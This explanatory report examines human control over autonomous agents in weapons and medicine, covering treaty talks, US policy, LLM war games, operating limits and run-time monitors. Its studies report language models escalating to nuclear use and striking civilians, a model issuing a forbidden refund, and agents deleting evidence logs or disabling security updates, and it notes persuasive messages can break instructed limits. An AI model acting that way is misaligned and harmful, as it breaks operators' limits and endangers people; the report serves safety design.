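Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

By July 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that many states regarded as a basis for a treaty. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and set out detailed measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The draft also no longer contained a clause that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

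The CCW's review conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva in the third week of November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. That is about three times as many as the Congressional Research Service lists as wanting a pre-emptive ban, because many governments would accept regulation but not prohibition.

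Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last night. His account is detailed, though he is hardly neutral, since he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol became a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to define, and then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that phrase. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

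The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press this was a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Because the new process also runs on consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

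Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a procedure that would let a majority of the CCW's members, 65 or more, convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia. If the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty, it might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to use them soon.

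### American policy, Anthropic and the Senate

US policy does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, even those that target people, and has no general rule that a human must be in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who claims that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the Phalanx in automatic mode can fire without an operator's approval.

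Despite the lack of a ban, Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

The absence of a ban became important in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, disagreed over how the military could use it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Because neither statute nor policy forbids autonomous weapons, "all lawful purposes" would have included them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are too unreliable to run such weapons, but he did not object to them in principle and said they might one day be needed for national defence. When the company refused to drop its exceptions,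 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon moved to declare it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

A supplier's contract is a weak way to limit the use of force, because the customer can switch to another supplier. Anthropic's exception was also narrow. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. If officers approve the targets that software suggests, the software is a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, so neither Anthropic's exception nor the ICRC's proposed treaty covers it.

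Congress may write some limits into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules repeat the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its mission, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. If Congress means the supervision requirement literally, the rules come close to requiring a human on the loop, which would be hard to achieve with a drone designed to keep working after it loses contact.

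The text does not ban these technologies, and the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. The bill is also not yet law. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, and the House and Senate must agree on a single version before the president can sign it. In recent years, the signing has come in the second half of December.

### Nuclear launch

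Governments come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision itself. The Senate committee's bill would go further and forbid the United States from using AI to decide on a launch or detonation.

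An error in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would be irreversible, and engineers have no record of real nuclear exchanges on which to train or test a machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. He drew on knowledge of American strategy that the warning system did not have. One case does not prove that people will always be sceptical, but it is a good argument for keeping a person in a position to question such warnings.

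The 2022 pledge covers the steps that inform a decision, while the 2024 pledge mentions only the decision. The Senate text likewise leaves out nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover. A president could therefore make the final choice personally, in a few minutes, from a threat assessment and target list that software had produced.

The latest statements are broader and vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported the same month that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Read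 literally, the agreement would rule out the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, but if switching the gun on counts as involvement, it would rule out very little.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out how language models would behave if leaders relied on them in a crisis. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a set of nuclear war games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

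At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever surrendered or made concessions, however badly it was losing, although the models did sometimes reduce the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in open-ended games, but escalated sharply when the game had a known final turn.

Toby Drinkall's 2025 study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets as commanders in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions of the world. All three models sometimes attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule of distinction. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The study's score for the civilian casualties the models would accept rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns.

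These results are weak evidence of how likely a real war would be. The models were writing text in a game where nobody could die, and they may have treated it as fiction in which a crisis is supposed to build. Payne's scenarios put heavy pressure on both sides, and no people played the same games, so it is hard to know how many would also have resorted to nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, which might behave better or worse.

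Such games are more useful for finding faults. They can show that two models differ widely on the same task, or that one becomes more likely to choose actions that harm civilians as a conflict continues. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is the kind of fault that matters most to an army, because staff who had tested the model only in exercises without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

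## Limits set before the agent acts

Nobody can predict everything an agent will do, but its users can restrict what it is able to do. These restrictions make up its operating envelope, which has much the same parts in medicine and war. The envelope specifies the tasks the agent may carry out, the patients or types of target it may act on, where and when it may act, and the maximum dose or number of engagements. It also specifies what information the agent needs before acting and when it must refer the decision to a person.

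The limits depend on each other. A drone that may attack only radars is still dangerous if it may search a whole province for a week. Each limit also has to be something a machine can check. Software cannot apply "stable patients only" until someone translates it into, say, six months of pharmacy records with no change of dose. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, a renewal goes to a physician when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", so whoever sets the thresholds decides which renewals a physician sees. Much of the work of setting limits therefore happens in negotiation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most applicants go through several rounds of revisions to their eligibility criteria, decision boundaries and drug lists.

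### Instructed limits and enforced limits

A developer can tell an agent its limits. With a language model, this means writing "never change a dose" into the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The model will usually comply, but it processes the instruction as text alongside whatever the patient writes, and a persuasive or confusing message can lead it to break the limit. A developer can also enforce the limit with separate software or hardware that the agent cannot change, which blocks a command to double the dose even if the model produces one.

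Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared giving a model rules in its instructions with enforcing them through a separate program. They used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it although its instructions forbade this. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 per cent. The researchers then added a program that records every command and its result, and checks each new command against the rules before it runs. If a command would break a rule, the model has to produce a different one. With this program in place, both models followed the rules 100 per cent of the time.

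Newer models probably follow instructions more closely, but the perfect score does not depend on the model. A program that blocks every command breaking a written rule will score perfectly on those rules, even if the rules are bad. Refund policies are also much easier to write as formal rules than good medical practice is.

Blocking an agent's actions does not necessarily make it less useful. In the same experiment, Claude completed slightly more tasks with the checks than without them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests this is because a small fixed check can stop a mistaken database change that would have made the task impossible to finish. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), however, agents often ran out of turns before they found a permitted alternative, although enforcement intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 per cent of episodes. *Soteria* (2026) addressed this by giving the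 agent a plan that software had already checked, so that it had a permitted route to return to. The agent broke no rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best competing methods.

Blocking therefore works best when the agent has another option. When the software blocks a patient's renewal, the alternative is usually a doctor, and someone has to make sure one is available. Most of these checkers are run-time monitors, separate components that can override an agent while it runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that they guarantee safety only for the next step or the next few, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

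Physical limits are the hardest to bypass. A drone with fuel for twenty minutes cannot search for an hour, whatever its software does. But physical limits alone are often too loose. An insulin pump cannot deliver more than its reservoir holds, but a full reservoir can contain a lethal dose, so the pump also needs a lower cap in software.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by text or voice, and the app replies with instructions based on a treatment plan set by their clinician. The software has separate conversation and clinical services. The FDA's documents do not mention a language model. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that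 the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software of its kind with a patient-facing language model. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a locked algorithm calculates the dose, always giving the same result for the same inputs.

The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, no single adjustment may exceed 20 per cent. The app may raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but may lower it daily, because too much insulin can do harm within hours. Repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.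 This is sensible because nobody has to list every symptom in advance.

The maximum dose is necessary even though each step is small, because four increases of 20 per cent would more than double the dose (1.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.07) in less than two weeks at the shortest interval.

The weak point is the step where the model turns the patient's words into inputs for the protocol. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150. With a target range of 80 to 130, a reading of 115 calls for no change, while 150 may count towards an increase. The algorithm would then apply its rules correctly but produce the wrong dose. Likewise, the app locks only if the model classifies "I came over a bit funny last night" as a symptom. The caps limit the damage from such errors, and the patient may notice an odd dose before injecting it.

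The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later versions of UpDoc to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and readings entered in a new way must match typed ones exactly. An engineer can easily test this for readings from a glucose meter, but testing it for speech is harder. UpDoc's developers did no clinical testing for the clearance, so the clearance is not evidence that patients who talk to the app end up with better glucose levels or fewer dangerous lows.

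### Permissions and approval before irreversible actions

An agent's tools also limit what it can do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries advise giving an agent only the access its task needs. They describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. Its permissions allow both, so the agent deletes logs that an investigator would need as evidence.

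A prescription-renewal agent could have a tool that accepts only the number of an existing prescription and a choice of 30, 60 or 90 days. With no field for a drug or a dose, the agent could not change either, however the conversation went. The software behind the tool should also check the agent's permission every time the agent uses it. The agencies warn that if a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

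They also advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out prescribing and most military uses, though they acknowledge in the same guidance that agents already operate in defence.

Some permitted actions still need a person's agreement because nobody can undo them. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* says the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August discussion paper lists human checkpoints before irreversible actions among the skills that developers might test in an agent. But if the agent has to recognise when to stop and ask, the checkpoint is only an instructed limit. Developers can enforce it by letting the agent prepare an order but not release it. Separate software holds the order until a person approves it,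 and cancels the approval if the agent then changes the order.

Designers also have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. A prescription is easy to cancel before the patient collects it and much harder afterwards. If every action needs approval, people have to approve hundreds of routine requests and tend to stop reading them.

### The envelope of a renewal agent

Doctronic's agreement is a good example of an envelope because most of its limits address a recognisable harm.

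| Limit | Harm it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Renewals only, with no new drugs or changes to treatment | A drug or dose that no clinician chose for this patient |
| Identity check by an outside service | One person collecting extra supplies through several accounts |
| Photograph of the label, matched to the patient's name | The wrong drug or strength, or someone else's medicine |
| Search of pharmacy dispensing records | Renewal of an old dose after a doctor has changed it |
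| 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and a limited number of renewals | Years of treatment without a review |
| Listed drugs only, and no controlled substances | Addiction, resale and drugs too risky to renew by questionnaire |
| Questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses | A drug that has become unsafe for this patient |
| Referral to a physician if information conflicts or the patient asks | A software decision in a case its guidelines do not fit |

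The drug list is a stronger limit than the questions, because the software can check a drug's name against the list every time, while the questions depend on the patient's answers. The Utah Department of Commerce reports that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but it says that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

One set of limits may not suit every drug on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed extra conditions for apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots. Before each refill, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned surgery. Any yes would send the request to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would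 have to see a physician at about day 90 for a kidney check, because failing kidneys can let some of these drugs build up in the blood. The software could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone, because doctors intend those courses to end.

### A weapon's search area

For a weapon that looks for its own target, the size of the search area largely determines how many civilians it could mistake for one. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find a rocket launcher mounted on a lorry. There are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the drone's software mistakes 2 per cent of them for the launcher. For a search area of 40 square kilometres, the expected number of false matches is:

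0.5 × 40 × 0.02 = 0.4

The area contains about 20 civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about one in three. In an area of 10 square kilometres, with about five civilian vehicles, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls to about one in ten.

The smaller area is an improvement only if the commander has good reason to think the launcher is there. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the original 40 square kilometres, searching a quarter of the area cuts both the number of false matches and the chance of finding the launcher to a quarter, so the number of false matches for each launcher found stays the same. Good intelligence also goes out of date quickly, because a lorry travelling at 30 kilometres per hour can drive from the centre of a circular 10-square-kilometre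 area to its edge in under four minutes.

A longer search also increases the risk to civilians. If traffic replaces all 20 vehicles in the larger area within an hour, the drone will see about 40, and the expected number of false matches doubles to 0.8. Limits on area and duration should therefore be set together, and the Department of Defense requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. A cap on engagements limits how many wrong vehicles the drone can destroy, to one if it has a single warhead, but does not make the first mistake less likely.

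The 2 per cent is also an average. If the software always mistakes one model of delivery van for the launcher, the risk depends on whether the area contains a depot for those vans.

### How envelopes fail

An agent may be unable to tell that it has gone outside the limits set for it. A drone that locates itself by satellite can cross its boundary without detecting it if an enemy fakes the signals. UpDoc is not for people with type 1 diabetes, but some adults whose type 1 develops slowly are first diagnosed with type 2, and the app relies solely on the clinician's diagnosis. Doctronic's search of dispensing records shows which drugs pharmacies supplied, but not a worrying kidney test or a hospital letter that told the patient to stop taking one of them.

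Utah's officials considered requiring patients to share their medical record or have a free video appointment before a renewal. They decided against it partly because about 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and the rule might exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help. They recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to do either, and ask those who decline for a reason. They argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most, but in the same memorandum they asked for laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, which weakens that argument.

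Conditions can also change after someone activates the agent. If families fleeing a bombardment drive into the smaller search area and raise the density of civilian vehicles tenfold, the expected number of false matches rises from 0.1 to 1, even though the drone is still within every limit its commander set. A 90-day prescription has a similar weakness, because the patient answers the software's questions about new illnesses on the day of the renewal and may not get them again for three months.

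The envelope may also omit a hazard. The cyber agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a computer system running and switches off security updates because they require a restart. In Utah, several doctors or pharmacists reviewed Doctronic's drug list before the launch and had some of the riskier drugs removed, but the list still included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be deadly after a heart attack. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about such drugs, and the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide and the rest of its class. Until then, the software could have renewed it without breaking any rule about permitted drugs. A physician would still have seen the request, because doctors were reviewing every refill order as of July, though the company expected to end those reviews soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

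## Monitors and fallbacks that take over from an unsafe agent

Limits set in advance cannot respond to later events, so designers of dangerous machines usually add a run-time monitor that switches to a fallback when the machine is about to do harm.

In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called to him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, software on the student's aircraft called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general method. Auto GCAS was supervising a person, but engineers can use the same arrangement to supervise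 a controller they do not fully trust.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces to 2001 work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller does the job as long as it stays clear of danger. A decision module switches between it and a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified against its requirements. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747. The broader term, run-time assurance, also covers monitors that adjust the complex controller's commands instead of replacing them.

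On the F-16, Auto GCAS begins its cycle by sensing the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and combining them with a stored map of the terrain. It must also check these inputs, because a failed navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If a subsystem it depends on has failed, it does not intervene.

The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment. It doesn't infer the pilot's intent, because a pilot diving at a target and one who has blacked out may be on the same course.

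The switching rule checks whether the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer. If it does, the fallback takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The F-16 always uses this manoeuvre, although a more elaborate system could calculate a better escape for each situation. Engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training.

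Control returns to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched system, because the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Without a latch, control could switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers. Some systems stay latched until a person investigates and resets them.

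This design lets engineers replace the complex controller without verifying the monitor and fallback again. The controller still has to perform well, because a drone whose fallback takes over every few seconds may be safe but will accomplish little.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, sets out a version of this architecture with several fallbacks, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These fallbacks can conflict. If a drone is about to hit a hill and enter a no-fly zone, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the hill by entering the zone. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it would cost much more and take longer to develop.

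### The switching condition

Because every fallback takes time to work, the monitor has to act before the danger arrives. It should override the agent if the states that the system could reach before the fallback takes effect include an unsafe state. If R is the set of those reachable states and U is the set of unsafe ones, the monitor overrides the agent when R and U have any state in common:

R ∩ U ≠ ∅

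A state has to count as unsafe once the fallback can no longer prevent harm, even if the harm has not happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, too close for any brakes to stop it in time.

Consider a cart that delivers medicines along a hospital corridor at up to 2 metres per second. Its emergency brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the agent keeps driving at full speed until the brakes engage, so the cart needs this distance to stop:

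2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 metres

The monitor must therefore brake when an obstacle is 2 metres ahead. At twice the speed, the distance triples to 6 metres. Both distances are for an obstacle that stands still. If a child runs towards the slower cart at 2 metres per second, the child covers 3 metres in the 1.5 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the monitor has to brake when the child is 5 metres away.

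An aircraft has many more variables than a cart, and engineers can rarely calculate exactly which states it can recover from. They can work out an approximate region beforehand, which makes the check during flight quick. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that such fixed approximations tend to be overcautious for complicated systems, which prevents the agent from taking some safe actions. Auto GCAS instead simulates its recovery during flight, but these forecasts become less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

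A fallback does not always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead checks each new backup plan for safety during operation. If a plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

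### Switching too late or too often

A monitor that waits too long fails to prevent the harm, while one that acts too early interrupts a system that was working. The right balance depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that the danger is real, overriding the agent is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a needless override

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless override, the monitor should act as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Lift doors work roughly on this principle, reopening at the slightest sign of an obstruction because crushing someone is far worse than making passengers wait.

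The designers of the Auto GCAS collision avoidance system, by contrast, ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A needless pull-up can ruin an attack or a landing. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The formula accounts for this effect only if the harm assigned to a needless override includes the protection lost afterwards.

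To find out which overrides pilots would regard as needless, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers then decided that an Auto GCAS override would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the system could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots who need to fly very low can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

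### The record of Auto GCAS

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in 12 incidents since late 2014, on its web page *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the total as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so recent saves may be missing.

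Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the software. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. The F-16 count is probably more reliable than this disagreement suggests, because the 1.5-second limit means the software acts only after an alert pilot would have. But a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and occasions when it pulled up needlessly. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but this figure describes what the system should be able to do, not a rate observed in service.

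The US Navy will also begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, agents trained by machine learning flew it 21 times in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of the later flights were dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. If the aircraft exceeded preset limits, it disconnected the experimental software and returned to its ordinary flight controls. Developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Verifying each new version as thoroughly as an ordinary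 autopilot would have made this far slower.

Disconnecting the agent ends whatever it was doing, so researchers have also tried a gentler kind of monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software blends the pilot's command with a fallback, usually a level turn back the way the aircraft came:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

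The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the boundary of the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The pilot therefore feels growing resistance instead of a sudden loss of control.

On five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the software completed all 14 tests. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between them. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a short delay. Designers can allow for this by setting the software's limit slightly inside the real one.

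These tests are good evidence that blending works on a real aircraft, but a person was flying instead of a learned controller. This matters less because the software treats all commands the same way, whatever their source. However, a learned controller could still find weaknesses that pilots did not think to try. The mathematical model behind the guarantee also left out wind, and a floor more than three miles up leaves plenty of room for error.

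The newest flights rely on a person as the fallback. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that a modified F-16 flew in July 2026 with equipment that lets an AI agent control it. The pilot stays on the loop and can switch between human and AI control.

### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin systems apply the same reasoning to a slower danger. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and falling by 2 every minute. If the fall continues, the level in 30 minutes will be:

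120 − 2 × 30 = 60 mg/dL

That is below 70, the usual threshold for low blood glucose, so the pump stops delivery now, even though 120 is a healthy level. Insulin under the skin keeps working for hours, so stopping at 70 would be too late. Even stopping now may not be enough, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The wearer may still have to eat sugar, so the system also needs an alarm.

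Now suppose that the true level is 120 but the sensor reads 60 too high. The pump receives a reading of 180 and forecasts 120 in half an hour, so it continues the dose and may increase it. The forecast drops below 70 only after 25 minutes, when the reading drops below 130. By then the wearer's true level is already 70 and still falling. The switching rule worked as designed, but the monitor and the controller shared a faulty sensor.

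A reading that is too low causes the opposite error, and the pump withholds insulin that the wearer needs. This can happen for a while when a sleeper lies on the sensor. An hour of it does little harm, but a persistent fault is more serious. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could read too low for long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly connected with the fault. Software can reject an impossible jump from one reading to the next, but people can usually detect a plausible wrong reading only by testing a drop of blood.

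A missing reading is easier to handle because the pump can detect it. After about 20 minutes without a signal, Tandem's Control-IQ system returns to the background insulin rate that the clinician set. Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses the lower of that rate and the one its software has been using. The wearer is then roughly as safe as someone with an ordinary pump. But the preset rate is meant for an average day and may be too high for someone who has just run ten kilometres.

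The evidence that these systems help is strong. In a 2019 trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, Sue Brown and colleagues found that people who used Control-IQ for six months increased the share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61 to 71 per cent. The comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without the automatic controller, stayed at 59 per cent. The difference between the groups was more than two and a half hours a day.

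Registry data are more mixed. Beate Karges and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 14,000 children and young adults, most of them in Germany, who used pumps and sensors with or without automatic control. Those with automatic control had fewer comas from low glucose, at about 0.6 per 100 people per year against 0.9. But they had more cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, at about 1.7 against 1.0. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Blocked tubes are one possible explanation for the extra ketoacidosis. When a tube is blocked, the controller orders more and more insulin that never arrives, and a wearer who trusts the controller may notice late. A monitor that checks only the dose ordered, not the dose delivered, would miss the blockage.

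### Choosing a fallback

A fallback can stop the system, hold its current setting, return to an earlier one, hand control to a person or continue in a reduced mode, but none of these is safe in every situation.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A delivery cart in a corridor | A ventilator, or an aircraft in flight |
| Hold | A ventilator whose oxygen sensor has slipped off for a minute | A patient who is getting worse |
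| Return | An insulin pump that goes back to its background rate | A patient whose needs have changed since the clinician set the rate |
| Hand over | An anaesthetist beside the patient | A patient who is asleep, or a medic who is busy with someone else |
| Continue in a reduced mode | A drone that can still film but not fire | A fault that also affects the basic functions |

A patient paralysed by an anaesthetist cannot breathe unaided, and without ventilation the brain begins to suffer damage within minutes. Switching off the ventilator is therefore more dangerous than most faults that might prompt it, so the fallback has to be another way of breathing for the patient. If the software that adjusts the settings fails, the ventilator can continue with preset breaths. If the machine fails, a nurse can ventilate the patient by squeezing a bag. The international standard for closed-loop medical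 controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, calls for a defined fallback mode.

An airliner with a faulty flight computer can usually fly straight and level while the crew deals with the fault, but a fighter under attack that did so would be an easy target. Even the Auto GCAS pull-up can be dangerous in combat, because climbing out of a valley can expose the aircraft to radar it was hiding from, which is another reason to let the pilot override the system. The best fallback depends on which danger is greater at the time, and the monitor may have information about only one of them.

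Handing over to a person only works if that person can take over in time. Agler (2026), an FDA official, warns in the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that people who interact less with a device may lose track of the patient's condition. Designers can gain time by combining fallbacks. For example, a ventilator can hold its settings and sound an alarm, then switch to preset breaths if nobody responds.

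### Lost radio links

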